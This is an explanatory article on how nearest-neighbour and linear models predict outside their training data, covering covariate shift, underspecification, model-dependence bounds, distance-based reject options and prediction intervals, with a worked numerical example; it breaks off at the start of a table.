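# How nearest-neighbour, linear and other learned models predict outside their training data

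## What a fitted model knows, and why its data leave the rest open

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown about a case from what is already known about it, such as the price of a house from its floor area and age, or a diagnosis from a set of blood tests. The known quantities are called features. An input is one combination of feature values, and the input space is the set of all possible inputs. In statistics and machine learning, people usually derive the rule from training data, which are past examples with known outputs, rather than write it by hand. Fitting a model means having a computer search a family of candidate rules for one whose predictions come close to those outputs.

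The fitted rule returns an output for every point in the input space, but the training data cover only part of that space, often a very small part. For example, a house-price model fitted to flats of 30 to 120 square metres will still return a price for 4,000 square metres. Extrapolation means predicting for an input outside the region the training data cover. An unfamiliar input, called "out-of-distribution" in research papers, is one from a region with little or no training data.

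Two of the simplest kinds of model behave very differently there. A k-nearest-neighbour model finds the k training examples closest to the new input and predicts their average output or, when the output is a category, the class most common among them. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. To fit a linear model, the computer looks for the weights and the constant that give the smallest training error, usually the average squared gap between prediction and known output over the n training examples:

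training error = (1/n) × Σ (prediction for xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Many other models, including neural networks, are also fitted by minimising an error of this sort. The nearest-neighbour model is unusual because it only stores the training examples, and the analyst picks k.

### An example small enough to check by hand

A training set has one feature, x, and eleven inputs, x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 10. The true relation is y = x + 0.05x², without noise, so the outputs rise from 0 at x = 0 to 6.25 at x = 5 and 15 at x = 10. An analyst wants to predict y at x = 12, a little past the edge of the data, and at x = 30, three times the largest training input. The true outputs there are 19.2 and 75, but the analyst has only the eleven training points.

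Suppose the analyst fits a straight line by minimising the average squared error. The result, 1.5x − 0.75, is a good fit by the usual standards. It accounts for about 99% of the variation in the outputs, and its largest error is 0.75, at the two ends. With data this clean, a plot of the errors would show the curvature. If each output also had measurement noise of about one unit, the curvature would usually go unnoticed.

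### Inputs that move, relations that change

Once a model is in use, its inputs can change while the relation between input and output stays the same, which researchers call covariate shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on cough recordings from hospitals and then released as a phone application, where users cough into whatever microphone their phone has. The relation itself can also change, which is called concept shift. For example, the same house may sell for more after a new railway station opens nearby. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) writes covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, and concept shift as a change in p(y|x), the distribution of outputs given an input.

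Extrapolation belongs with covariate shift, where the inputs change, rather than with changes in how the output depends on the inputs. The distinction matters in practice because a check on the inputs alone might detect the phone microphones but cannot detect the railway station, since the houses have the same features as before.

The distinction becomes less clear where extrapolation begins. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the training distribution fixes p(y|x) only where training inputs can occur. Outside that region the old relation is mathematically arbitrary. It cannot be sampled there, so no one can estimate from samples whether it "still holds". They instead compare outputs at new inputs with outputs at nearby training inputs. This gives a quantity that can be estimated, but it does not recover the old relation at the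 new input. In the running example, y = x + 0.05x² holds at every x by stipulation, so any error at x = 30 comes entirely from the model and not from a change in the relation.

### Two meanings of "confident"

People often complain that models are confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. This can refer to two different faults, that the model gives no warning or that it outputs a high confidence score.

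*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, a 2006 article by the political scientists King and Zeng, uses a linear model of income to illustrate that a model gives no warning when it predicts far outside its data. If the model estimates that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, it predicts that ten more years add $10,000 and fifty more years add $50,000. The calculation is the same each time, and it doesn't account for the fact that nobody in the data has fifty extra years of schooling. The model outputs only a number, and any confidence in that number comes from the reader, who takes the lack of a warning as reassurance.

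A model's output can also express certainty, through a high class probability or a narrow prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true output with a given probability such as 95%. For a linear model, the interval does usually widen away from the data, which gives some warning, but King and Zeng object that its calculation still assumes the model's form holds at any distance. Past American data can support a fairly certain answer about how far a US president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. For a rise of 200 points, the same formula gives a wider interval, which is correct if the model still holds there, but there is very little reason to think it does. One critic, Phil Schrodt, suggested using the regression's own prediction variance to measure how far a question strays from the data. King and Zeng replied in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical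 Inference* (2007) that the variance formula holds only if the linear model does, so it cannot also test how much the answer depends on that model.

### Why fitting leaves distant regions open

The training error in the running example is an average of eleven terms, one for each training input. It has no term for x = 12 or x = 30. Two candidate rules that agree from 0 to 10 therefore have the same training error, however much they differ beyond 10, so ranking candidates by training error gives no reason to prefer either.

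One such rule follows the true curve up to x = 10 and then stays flat at 15. Another follows the curve up to x = 10 and then continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 2. Both pass through all eleven points exactly, as the true curve does.

| x | True curve | Best-fitting line | Curve to 10, then flat | Curve to 10, then straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
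| 5 | 6.25 | 6.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 15 | 14.25 | 15 | 15 |
| 12 | 19.2 | 17.25 | 15 | 19 |
| 30 | 75 | 44.25 | 15 | 55 |

At x = 30, the three rules with zero training error predict 15, 55 and 75. The line fits the training data slightly worse, but its prediction is closer to the true value than the flat rule's.

To check that a model hasn't merely memorised its training data, analysts usually hold back some examples as a test set, fit the model to the rest and measure its error on the test set. This works well for detecting memorisation, but it can't check predictions outside the training range, because the test examples come from the same source as the others and so also lie between 0 and 10. A million of them would reveal the straight line's small errors, but the flat rule, the straight continuation and the true curve would still all score perfectly. The mathematical guarantees that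 go with fitting have the same limit. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that these guarantees typically rely on test cases coming from the same distribution as the training cases, and that without further assumptions there is no information in a region without data.

Data can leave a model's predictions open even when the analyst has exactly the right model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with an epidemic simulated from the standard equations in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. The paper fits the same equations to the early infections only, estimating the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible,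 infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine that rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.35 per day with D = 10 days and β = 1.25 per day with D = 1 day both give growth of 0.25 per day, but about 36% of the population are infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 2% at the peak of the second. The paper shows two fits that match the early data identically and predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which fit the computer returned depended on the value of D at which it started its search.

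Their real-data example is less extreme and probably closer to what most analysts meet. They built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants, differing only in which of several near-duplicate variants each model used. The models performed about equally well on held-out British data, but their performance varied far more on people outside the British group. A model's rank on the British data correlated only weakly with its rank on the others (0.135). The example shows how little an analyst can learn from a held-out score about performance on a different population, though it is not purely a case of extrapolation, because a new population can change the relation between inputs and output as well as the inputs themselves. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly concludes from experiments on images that analysts cannot use accuracy on familiar cases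 to choose a model for unfamiliar ones without adding assumptions.

King and Zeng conclude that, for predictions far from the data, looking for a better model is futile unless the analyst also has better data, better theory or a different question, because there is no evidence in that region for comparing the candidate models.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and distance

So far "outside the data" has meant "above 10", which is clear enough with one feature. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2009) gives the usual definitions for a data set with inputs at 0, 1 and 3. A prediction at one of those values rests directly on data. A prediction anywhere else between 0 and 3 is interpolation, and a prediction below 0 or above 3 is extrapolation. In the running example, a prediction at x = 4.5 is interpolation and one at x = 12 is extrapolation.

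With several features, the border becomes the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every training input, and under this stricter definition extrapolation means predicting outside the hull. Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A comment on diagnostic tools for counterfactual inference*, object that the hull test gives false alarms. Other writers define extrapolation as predicting outside the support, roughly the region where the process that produced the data could have put an input, whether or not it did so in this sample. The two definitions can disagree badly. If the inputs come from a normal distribution, whose support is the whole number line, no input counts as extrapolation by the support definition, however far it lies from anything observed. Engelke and colleagues also argue for judging extrapolation relative to the sample at hand, because estimation gets hard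 wherever data are thin, inside the support or not.

### How far apart two good models can be

King and Zeng's main result requires only a distance, not a border. They define model dependence at an input x as the gap between two plausible models' predictions there. Two models are plausible if both fit the data reasonably well and neither fits much better than the other where data are plentiful. Machine-learning researchers have a related idea. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) call the models that reach similar accuracy on a task the "Rashomon set", and their disagreement about individual cases "predictive multiplicity".

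The proof takes two models, g₁ and g₂, and a point X* at the centre of the data (or of a large cluster of data near the new input). It assumes that the models give about the same prediction at X*, and that each satisfies a Lipschitz condition over a region that includes both the data and the new input. This means that a straight line joining any two points on the model's graph in that region is never steeper than some finite limit, L₁ for g₁ and L₂ for g₂.

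Start by writing the gap at x in a roundabout way, adding and subtracting the predictions at X*:

g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(X*)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(X*)] + [g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)]

The first bracket is how far model 1 moves between the centre and x, the second is how far model 2 moves, and the third is the gap they started with. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so the gap at x is at most the three sizes added together. The slope condition then caps each model's movement at its L times the distance travelled, which gives

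|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X*| + |g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)|

The last term is close to zero by assumption. What remains grows in proportion to the distance from the data.

With X* = 5, the fitted line gives 6.75 at the centre and the true curve gives 6.25, a gap of 0.5. The line's slope is 1.5 everywhere. The curve's slope is 1 + 0.1x, which reaches 4 at x = 30. The distance from 5 to 30 is 25, so the bound at x = 30 is (1.5 + 4) × 25 + 0.5 = 138. The actual gap there is 75 − 44.25 = 30.75. At x = 12, the curve's steepest slope up to that point is 2.2, so the bound is 26.4. The actual gap is 1.95.

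The bound of 138 is loose for two reasons. Between 5 and 30 the line rises by 37.5 and the curve by 68.75. Because both rise, most of the movement cancels when we subtract one model from the other. But the proof must also cover the case where one model rises while the other falls, so it adds the two rises, which together with the starting gap gives 106.75. The rest of the 138 comes from using the curve's steepest slope over the whole interval.

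So the theorem gives an upper bound on the disagreement between two models, and the actual disagreement can be far smaller. For example, the lines 1.5x − 0.75 and 1.5x − 0.70 fit the eleven points about equally well and are exactly 0.05 apart everywhere, while the bound for that pair at x = 30 is just over 75. King and Zeng were careful to write in 2007 that inferences farther from the data "can be" more model-dependent. The result does not prove that distant predictions are wrong, or even that models must disagree about them.

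The proof as written also does not cover nearest-neighbour models, because the slope condition excludes any rule whose output jumps, and a nearest-neighbour model's output jumps whenever one neighbour replaces another. A more important limit in practice is that an analyst computing the ceiling from data alone would have to guess the slopes where there are no data. The figure of 4 for the curve's steepest slope came from knowing the curve all the way to x = 30, and between 0 and 10 the slope never exceeds 2.

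*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that good models stay good under a small covariate shift. A model within ε/2 of the best before the shift is within ε of the best after it, provided that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most ε²/8. This is reassuring about average performance but less reassuring about single predictions. Suppose that one new input in a hundred comes from far outside the training data and the rest come from the old distribution. The divergence is then only about 0.01, small enough for the theorem to apply with ε = 0.3, yet a classifier that gets all the distant cases wrong loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. If all the new inputs come from far outside, the divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

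### What could license a prediction out there

People often extrapolate successfully, but they do so by relying on assumptions as well as data. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort these assumptions into three groups: a known functional form, a known mechanism such as a physical law, and a constraint on the function's general behaviour, for instance that it keeps rising, repeats itself or has bounded slopes.

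A known form is the most powerful of these. If the analyst knows that the relation is a quadratic, any three of the eleven points determine it, and the prediction at x = 30 is exactly 75. But the form has to be right, and the data have to fix its unknowns, which they failed to do in the epidemic example. King and Zeng recall Mark Twain's calculation from the recent shortening of the Mississippi, at 1.3 miles a year. He concluded that the lower river must have been over 1,300,000 miles long a million years ago and would be a mile and three-quarters long in 742 years. A straight line may have described the recent record perfectly well, and the results are absurd only because Twain extended it so far beyond that record.

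In Pfister and Bühlmann's example, one can measure the strength of gravity in a laboratory and use the result to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket, because a physical law connects the two settings. The advantage of having a physical law is less clear in weather forecasting. *Beyond the record* (2026) observes that the equations of atmospheric motion have no special boundary at a historical record, whereas AI weather models learn from a few decades of past states. Engelke and colleagues cite several studies in which such models did worse than physical ones on record-breaking events. Yet *Beyond the record* also finds that AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes now outperform the leading physics-based systems on most of the variables and lead times examined, including beyond local records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) finds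 the same for record heat, but adds that this does not rule out limits on extrapolation beyond the training distribution. A record for one town may be ordinary weather somewhere else in the training data. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that a model without a built-in physical law will do worse than one with it.

Assuming bounded slopes requires less knowledge and gives a range instead of a single number. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the function is nowhere more extreme than it is within the observed region. Suppose the analyst knows the true curve from x = 0 to x = 10, where its slope lies between 1 and 2 and it reaches 15 at x = 10. If the slope stays within those bounds beyond 10, the output at x = 30 must lie between 15 + 20 × 1 = 35 and 15 + 20 × 2 = 55. The true output is 75, well above that range, because the slope keeps increasing. If the analyst instead applies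 the same kind of assumption to the rate at which the slope changes, which is 0.1 throughout the observed region, the range shrinks to the correct value, 15 + 20 × 2 + ½ × 0.1 × 20² = 75.

Both assumptions fit the data between x = 0 and x = 10 perfectly, and both would also fit more data from that interval. To choose between them, the analyst has to know something about where the data come from or measure an output beyond x = 10.

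## Working out what a nearest-neighbour model returns far from its data

A k-nearest-neighbour model does all its work when a new input x arrives. The computer measures the distance from x to every stored training input and then averages the outputs of the k closest:

prediction at x = (1/k) × Σ yᵢ, over the k training examples closest to x

"Distance" usually means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two points' feature values. Whether the model takes an average or a majority vote, it uses the distances only to choose the k nearest examples. A chosen example 20 units away therefore contributes as much as it would from 0.2 units away.

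### Moving away along a straight line

In the running example with k = 3, the neighbours of x = 5 are the training inputs 4, 5 and 6. Their outputs average 6.28, close to the true value of 6.25. As x increases, the neighbours change one at a time. The last change comes at x = 8.5, where the training inputs 7 and 10 are equally far away. Above that point the neighbours are always 8, 9 and 10, with outputs 11.2, 13.05 and 15, so the prediction stays at their average, 13.08. The model returns 13.08 both at x = 30, where the true value is 75, and at x = 300, where the true value is 4,800. With k = 1, the last change comes at x = 9.5, and the prediction is always 15 above that point.

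With k = 3, the prediction stops changing before x leaves the range of the training data. The model stores the correct output for x = 10, but it averages that output with two lower ones and returns 13.08.

The same thing happens with any number of features. Suppose an input starts at a point a and moves in a fixed direction u, so that after a distance t it has reached x = a + tu. For any two training inputs p and q, the difference between their squared distances from x is

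|x − p|² − |x − q|² = |a − p|² − |a − q|² + 2t × u·(q − p)

The t² terms cancel, leaving a linear function of t that crosses zero at most once, so p and q can swap places in the ranking of neighbours at most once. A finite training set has a finite number of pairs, so beyond some distance no more swaps occur and the prediction is constant. The ranking then depends on u·p, which measures how far p lies in the direction of travel. The prediction far away in a given direction is therefore the average output of the k training examples that lie farthest in that direction. Where examples tie, the one closer to the line of travel ranks first.

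Suppose the house-price model uses k = 1, and the two largest flats in its data are flat A, with 120 square metres, 80 years old and sold for $300,000, and flat B, with 115 square metres, 5 years old and sold for $400,000. For a 5-year-old home of 200 square metres, B is the nearest example, at a distance of 85 compared with about 110 for A, so the model predicts $400,000. For a 5-year-old home of 4,000 square metres, A is slightly nearer (3,880.7 compared with 3,885), so the model predicts $300,000, although A is 75 years older than the home. Above 680 square metres, the 5-square-metre difference in floor area between the two flats outweighs the 75-year difference in age.

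Duke University's lecture notes *Nearest Neighbor Predictors* (2021) describe the geometry for k = 1. Each training example has a cell containing every point closer to it than to any other example, and the prediction is constant within a cell. In the running example, the cell around x = 5 runs from 4.5 to 5.5, but the cell around x = 10 extends from 9.5 to infinity, so the prediction is the same for every x above 9.5. Decision trees also divide the input space into pieces with constant predictions, so they flatten out in a similar way.

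### Why weighting the neighbours barely helps

Analysts often give closer neighbours more weight, usually by dividing each output by its distance:

prediction at x = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) ÷ Σ (1 / dᵢ), over the k training examples closest to x

Here dᵢ is the distance from x to example i. When x coincides with a training input, the model returns that example's output. Weighting by distance can work well for inputs close to the training data. Seppäläinen, Kubečka and colleagues found it more accurate than equal weights for predicting the energies of molecules (*Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters*, 2025). But at x = 30 the three distances are 22, 21 and 20, so the weights are nearly equal, at 32%, 33% and 35%. The prediction is 13.14, compared with 13.08 for equal weights.

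| x | True output | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 3, weighted by 1/distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.28 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 13.08 | 15 |
| 12 | 19.2 | 15 | 13.08 | 13.52 |
| 30 | 75 | 15 | 13.08 | 13.14 |
| 300 | 4,800 | 15 | 13.08 | 13.09 |

The weighted prediction falls as x moves away from 10, while the true output rises. Other positive weights would not solve the problem, because the average would still lie between the smallest and largest numbers averaged. Putting all the weight on the nearest example would give only 15.

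For the same reason, a nearest-neighbour model can never predict a value outside the range of past outputs. With k = 3 and equal weights, the range is narrower, from 1.08 to 13.08, so the model cannot return the highest output in its training data. One advantage is that the model will never predict a negative price or a river over a million miles long. But its error can grow without limit. The error is about 62 at x = 30 and about 4,787 at x = 300, and it would be small only if the true relation happened to level off near the edge of the data.

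### Why the model looks sure

For numerical outputs, the spread of the neighbours' outputs is a natural measure of uncertainty, but it depends on how much those outputs vary, not on how far away the neighbours are. At x = 9, the neighbours' outputs run from 11.2 to 15, and the true output, 13.05, is near the middle. At x = 30, the neighbours are the same three examples, so the spread is the same, but the true output is 75. Near x = 1, where the curve is flatter, the outputs run only from 0 to 2.2. With k = 1, there is no spread.

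Seppäläinen and colleagues tested this kind of uncertainty estimate on 3,471 molecular clusters that were not in their model's training data. For each cluster, they calculated percentiles from the outputs of its neighbours. The true values fell below each percentile about as often as they should, for example about 5% of the time for the 5th percentile. This is good evidence that the estimate works for inputs similar to the training data, since the test clusters came from a random split of the same dataset. The researchers did not run this check on the larger clusters they held out in a separate experiment, where the estimate would have been more likely to fail.

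In classification, the corresponding number is the vote share, meaning the share of neighbours that belong to a class. *k nearest neighbours*, a set of course notes from the Swiss university EPFL, describes the usual method, which treats this share as the probability of the class. Suppose an analyst only wants to know whether the output in the running example is on target, meaning between 10 and 20. The training inputs 8, 9 and 10 are on target and the others are too low. At x = 7.6 the neighbours are 7, 8 and 9, so the model gives "on target" a probability of 67%. That answer is correct, as the true output is about 10.5. At x = 30 the model wrongly gives "on target" a probability of 100%, because all three neighbours are on target, and the probability would be the same at x = 3 million.

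Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, explains that Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that the vote share approaches the true class probability as k and the number of training examples grow without limit. In that limit, the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbour shrinks to zero, which is why the formula can ignore distance. This justification does not apply at x = 30, because the nearest neighbour is 20 units away.

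Weighting the votes by inverse distance doesn't fix this either, because if all k neighbours belong to one class, that class's weighted share is 100% at any distance. Dalitz also points out that the shares of the known classes must add up to one, so no share is left for a class missing from the training data.

Some confidence measures respond to distance. Dalitz describes one that uses the "nearest unlike neighbour", the closest training example whose class differs from that of the nearest example. The confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the two distances. At x = 12 the nearest on-target example is 2 away and the nearest off-target example is 5 away, which gives 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. At x = 30 the result is 1 − 20/23 = 0.13, and at x = 300 it is 0.01. However, the measure is also low near a border between classes (0.33 at x = 7.6), so the analyst cannot tell from a low value alone whether the input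 is far from the data or near a border. The measure is also very sensitive to outliers because it depends on only two training examples.

### What decides which past case the model matches

The prediction comes entirely from the matched examples, so any choice that changes the match, such as the units of a feature, can change the prediction. When the analyst recorded age in years, flat B was nearest to the 5-year-old home of 200 square metres. If the analyst records age in decades instead, the distance to A drops from about 110 to 80.4, while the distance to B stays at 85. A is now nearest, so the predicted price falls from $400,000 to $300,000.

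The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training data. The result then no longer depends on the units, but a typical difference in age gets the same weight as a typical difference in floor area, even if buyers care more about one than the other. For an input that moves away only in floor area, rescaling the ages only changes the floor area at which the model last switches examples (about 123 square metres with age in decades, instead of 680 with age in years). If floor area and age both keep increasing, the scaling can affect which examples the model matches however far the input moves.

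Irrelevant features cause a related problem, especially if they vary widely, according to the Duke notes. If an analyst left each flat's listing number in the data, differences of several thousand in listing number would far exceed the differences in floor area, and the model would match flats by when they went on sale. Fitting a linear model can push a useless feature's weight towards zero, but a standard nearest-neighbour model has no weights to fit, so the analyst has to remove the feature or choose a distance measure that ignores it.

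A computer can also learn the distance measure from the training data. Seppäläinen and colleagues used a method that stretches and shrinks combinations of features so that nearby examples better predict each other's outputs. On a standard collection of small organic molecules, with 25,000 training examples, the average error was 9.6 kcal/mol (a unit of energy) with plain Euclidean distance and about 3 kcal/mol with the learned distance. However, the test molecules were of the same kind as the training examples. A learned distance reflects how much each feature mattered within the training data, and a feature that barely varied there could be important elsewhere.

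Choosing k carries a similar risk. Averaging over more neighbours reduces the effect of noise. In EPFL's simulated example, the best k rose from 2 to 6 to 13 as the noise increased. Far from the data, though, a larger k means the average includes examples farther from the edge of the training set. In the running example, the frozen prediction is 15 with k = 1, 13.08 with k = 3 and 11.3 with k = 5. With k = 11 it is 6.75, the average of the whole training set. An analyst who chooses k by its accuracy on familiar inputs therefore also determines the prediction at x = 30, usually without thinking about it.

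### When every example is about equally far away

With many features, the distances between points can become so similar that it is unclear whether "nearest" means anything. Suppose each feature is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two random points is then a sum with one term per feature. For m features, its average is m/6 and its standard deviation is about 0.2 × √m. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.2/√m times the average, which is roughly 120% for one feature and 12% for a hundred.

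*When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) proved a more general version that does not need independent features. It assumes that the variance of the distances, relative to their average size, shrinks to zero as the number of features grows. The probability that the farthest training example is at most 1% farther away than the nearest then approaches 1, and the same holds for any other fixed margin above zero. In the paper's simulations with a million random points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest with one feature, but only four times as far with 20 features.

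Nearest-neighbour models can still be useful for data with many features, despite the theorem. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger object in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases* that such arguments rest on overly restrictive assumptions, and Beyer and colleagues describe exceptions. When they generated points with many features from only two underlying random numbers, the distances behaved as they would with two features. Real data often have similar structure. For example, in EPFL's notes, a one-neighbour classifier misclassifies only about 3% of new images of handwritten digits, even though each image has 784 pixels.

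Another exception is data that fall into tight clusters, provided that the new input falls inside one of them. Beyer and colleagues note that without this guarantee the theorem still applies, but to the choice of the nearest cluster. An unfamiliar input may fall outside every cluster. Even with one feature, the nearest and farthest training inputs can be almost equally distant if the new input is far enough from the data. At x = 4.6 the farthest training input is 13.5 times as far away as the nearest. At x = 30 the ratio is 1.5, and at x = 300 it is 1.03.

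### How nearest-neighbour models have done in tests

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested their models on clusters of sulphuric acid and water, which matter for particle formation in the atmosphere. They trained on the smaller clusters and tested on the largest ones, made of four acid and five water molecules. With 13,000 training examples, the best nearest-neighbour model had an average error of 1.63 kcal/mol. Kernel ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum over all the training examples instead of only the nearest few, had an error of 0.63. When they split the data at random, so that the test clusters were like the training ones, the errors were a little over 1 and 0.46. The nearest-neighbour model was less accurate on both tests, but they judged that both methods lost accuracy by a similar proportion on the larger clusters.

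This result is better than the frozen predictions in the running example would suggest, probably in part because the models predicted only the difference between a slow, accurate calculation of a cluster's binding energy and a fast, approximate one. The binding energy generally becomes more negative as the cluster grows, and a nearest-neighbour model cannot follow such a trend beyond its data. But the fast calculation was available for the large clusters too and could account for much of the trend.

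The same method can be applied to the running example by using the fitted line, 1.5x − 0.75, as the quick calculation and having the nearest-neighbour model predict what is left over. At x = 8, 9 and 10 the leftovers are −0.05, 0.3 and 0.75, which average 0.33. The combined prediction at x = 30 is 44.25 + 0.33 = 44.58. This is still far below the true value of 75, but much closer than the 13.08 that the nearest-neighbour model predicts on its own. Nearly all the improvement comes from the line, so the method depends on how good the quick calculation is.

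Hsieh (2020), in *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data*, recounts that in 1990 Kramer and Leonard compared a neural network with a one-neighbour classifier for diagnosing faults. The neural network did worse than the nearest-neighbour classifier when the task required extrapolation, because it assigned arbitrary classes to regions without training data. Barnard and Wessels followed this up in 1992 and found that neural networks classified well when interpolating but less well when extrapolating.

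These two results do not conflict, because a prediction that stays constant outside the training data can be wrong for a quantity and right for a class. A leak twice as large as any in the training data is still a leak, so the class of the most extreme known leak may well be correct. But the larger leak will probably cause a different pressure drop. The 1990 finding also concerns the neural networks of the time. It does not show that a one-neighbour classifier can recognise a kind of fault missing from its training data, which is impossible because the classifier always returns one of its stored classes.

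### Refusing an input because it is far away

A classifier can avoid some mistakes by giving no answer, but the earliest well-known rules for this covered only ambiguous inputs. Under C. K. Chow's rule, the classifier gives no answer when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold. Hellman analysed a nearest-neighbour version in *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option* (1970), in which the classifier gives no answer when fewer than k′ of the k neighbours belong to the same class. If the analyst in the on-target example requires all three neighbours to agree, the classifier gives no answer at x = 7.6, where its answer would have been right, but still gives a wrong answer at x = 30.

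Chow's rule would have the same weakness even if the analyst knew the exact distribution of every class in the training data. The probability of a class at x is its density there (how common inputs like x are within the class, weighted by how common the class is) divided by the total density of all the known classes. If the densities of two classes at a remote input are one in a billion and one in a trillion, the first class gets a probability of 99.9%, even though such inputs almost never occur in either class.

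Dasarathy (1980), in *Nosing Around the Neighborhood*, adapted nearest-neighbour classification to settings where some classes are missing from the training data. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson gave the two kinds of refusal separate names. They called Chow's rule an "ambiguity reject" and added a "distance reject" for inputs that lie too far from every known class. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, give both rules as formulas:

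ambiguity reject: highest class probability at x ≤ 1 − C_r

distance reject: total density at x < C_D

The analyst chooses the thresholds C_r and C_D. More recent papers, including *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), use the term "novelty rejection" for refusing inputs from regions with little or no training data.

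Boatas and colleagues had training data for only two catalytic converters, a fresh one and one so worn that it had just reached the emissions limit. Producing partly worn converters would have been too expensive. They used C_r = 0.3 and C_D = 0.02, so the system gave a diagnosis only if one class had a probability above 70% and the input was not too unusual. They also labelled two regions without data. An input between the two known classes probably came from a partly worn but still acceptable converter, and one on the far side of the worn class probably came from a converter in even worse condition. They based these labels on knowledge of how converters age, because the density could not supply them. The paper mainly demonstrates the method and leaves false-alarm rates to later tests.

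The simplest distance reject for a nearest-neighbour model uses the average distance to the k neighbours, which also serves as a general score for how unfamiliar an input is. In the running example with k = 3, the average is 0.8 at x = 7.6 and 21 at x = 30. With a threshold of 2, the model answers at x = 7.6 and refuses at x = 30, the reverse of what it did under the ambiguity rule. An analyst can apply both rules together. Dalitz explains that adding an "unknown" class to the training data is not an equivalent solution, because the training data cannot show how unknown cases are distributed.

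Dalitz tried the distance rule on 22 pages from two nineteenth-century books of Byzantine chant. The training data contained 5,462 intact symbols. The test pages contained 11,549 marks, including 843 broken, touching or unknown symbols and 2,771 specks of noise. The rule detected the damaged and unknown symbols well, even with a threshold that rejected few intact ones. It was much less reliable for noise, because many specks look like the dots and commas in the notation and so lie close to training examples.

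## Working out what a linear model returns, and how sure it says it is

A linear model's prediction keeps changing at the same rate far from the training data, where a nearest-neighbour model's prediction stops changing. In the running example, each extra unit of x adds 1.5 to the linear model's prediction, whether x is 5 or 300. The linear model's prediction interval widens with distance from the training data, but at x = 30 it still misses the true output by a long way. We can see why from the derivation of the interval's formula.

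### The prediction as a weighted sum of past outputs

Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the training inputs and outputs. Minimising the squared error leads to two conditions: the errors must add up to zero, and they must have no correlation with x. The first means that the line passes through the point (x̄, ȳ). The second determines the slope:

b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ Sxx, where Sxx = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

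In the running example, x̄ = 5, ȳ = 6.75, Sxx = 110 and the sum in the numerator is 165, so the slope is 1.5. The prediction is 6.75 + 1.5 × (x − 5), which simplifies to 1.5x − 0.75.

Substituting the formula for b into ȳ + b(x − x̄) turns the prediction into a weighted sum of the training outputs, Σ wᵢyᵢ, with weights

wᵢ = 1/n + (x − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄) ÷ Sxx

In the prediction at x = 5, every output has the same weight, 1/11. In the prediction at x = 30, the output at x = 10 has a weight of 1.23 and the output at x = 0 has a weight of −1.05. Negative weights let the line leave the range of past outputs, which a nearest-neighbour model cannot do, but they also magnify errors in the data. If the measurement at x = 10 were one unit too high, the prediction at x = 30 would rise by 1.23.

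### From the weights to an interval

Suppose that the true relation is a straight line and that each output differs from it by independent noise with standard deviation σ. The variance of the prediction is then σ² × Σ wᵢ². When we square and add the weights, the cross terms cancel, which leaves σ² × h, where

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Sxx

This quantity is the leverage of the input x. (Analysts also use it on its own as a measure of unfamiliarity, with a cut-off.) The new output has noise of its own, with variance σ², so the gap between the new output and the prediction has variance σ²(1 + h). The analyst doesn't know σ and estimates it by s, the square root of the sum of squared errors divided by n − 2. The prediction interval is

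prediction ± t × s × √(1 + h)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in s. For a 95% interval and eleven training points, t is 2.26.

The "1" under the square root often matters more than h. Penn State's course notes *SLR Estimation & Prediction* relate skin cancer deaths to latitude in the United States. The 95% interval for the average death rate spans 11 deaths per 10 million people at 40 degrees north, close to the centre of the data, and about 30 at 28 degrees. The interval for a single location widens only from about 78 to 82, because most of its width comes from the variation between places at the same latitude.

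In the running example the squared errors add up to 2.145, so s = √(2.145/9) = 0.488.

| x | Leverage h | Prediction | 95% interval | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
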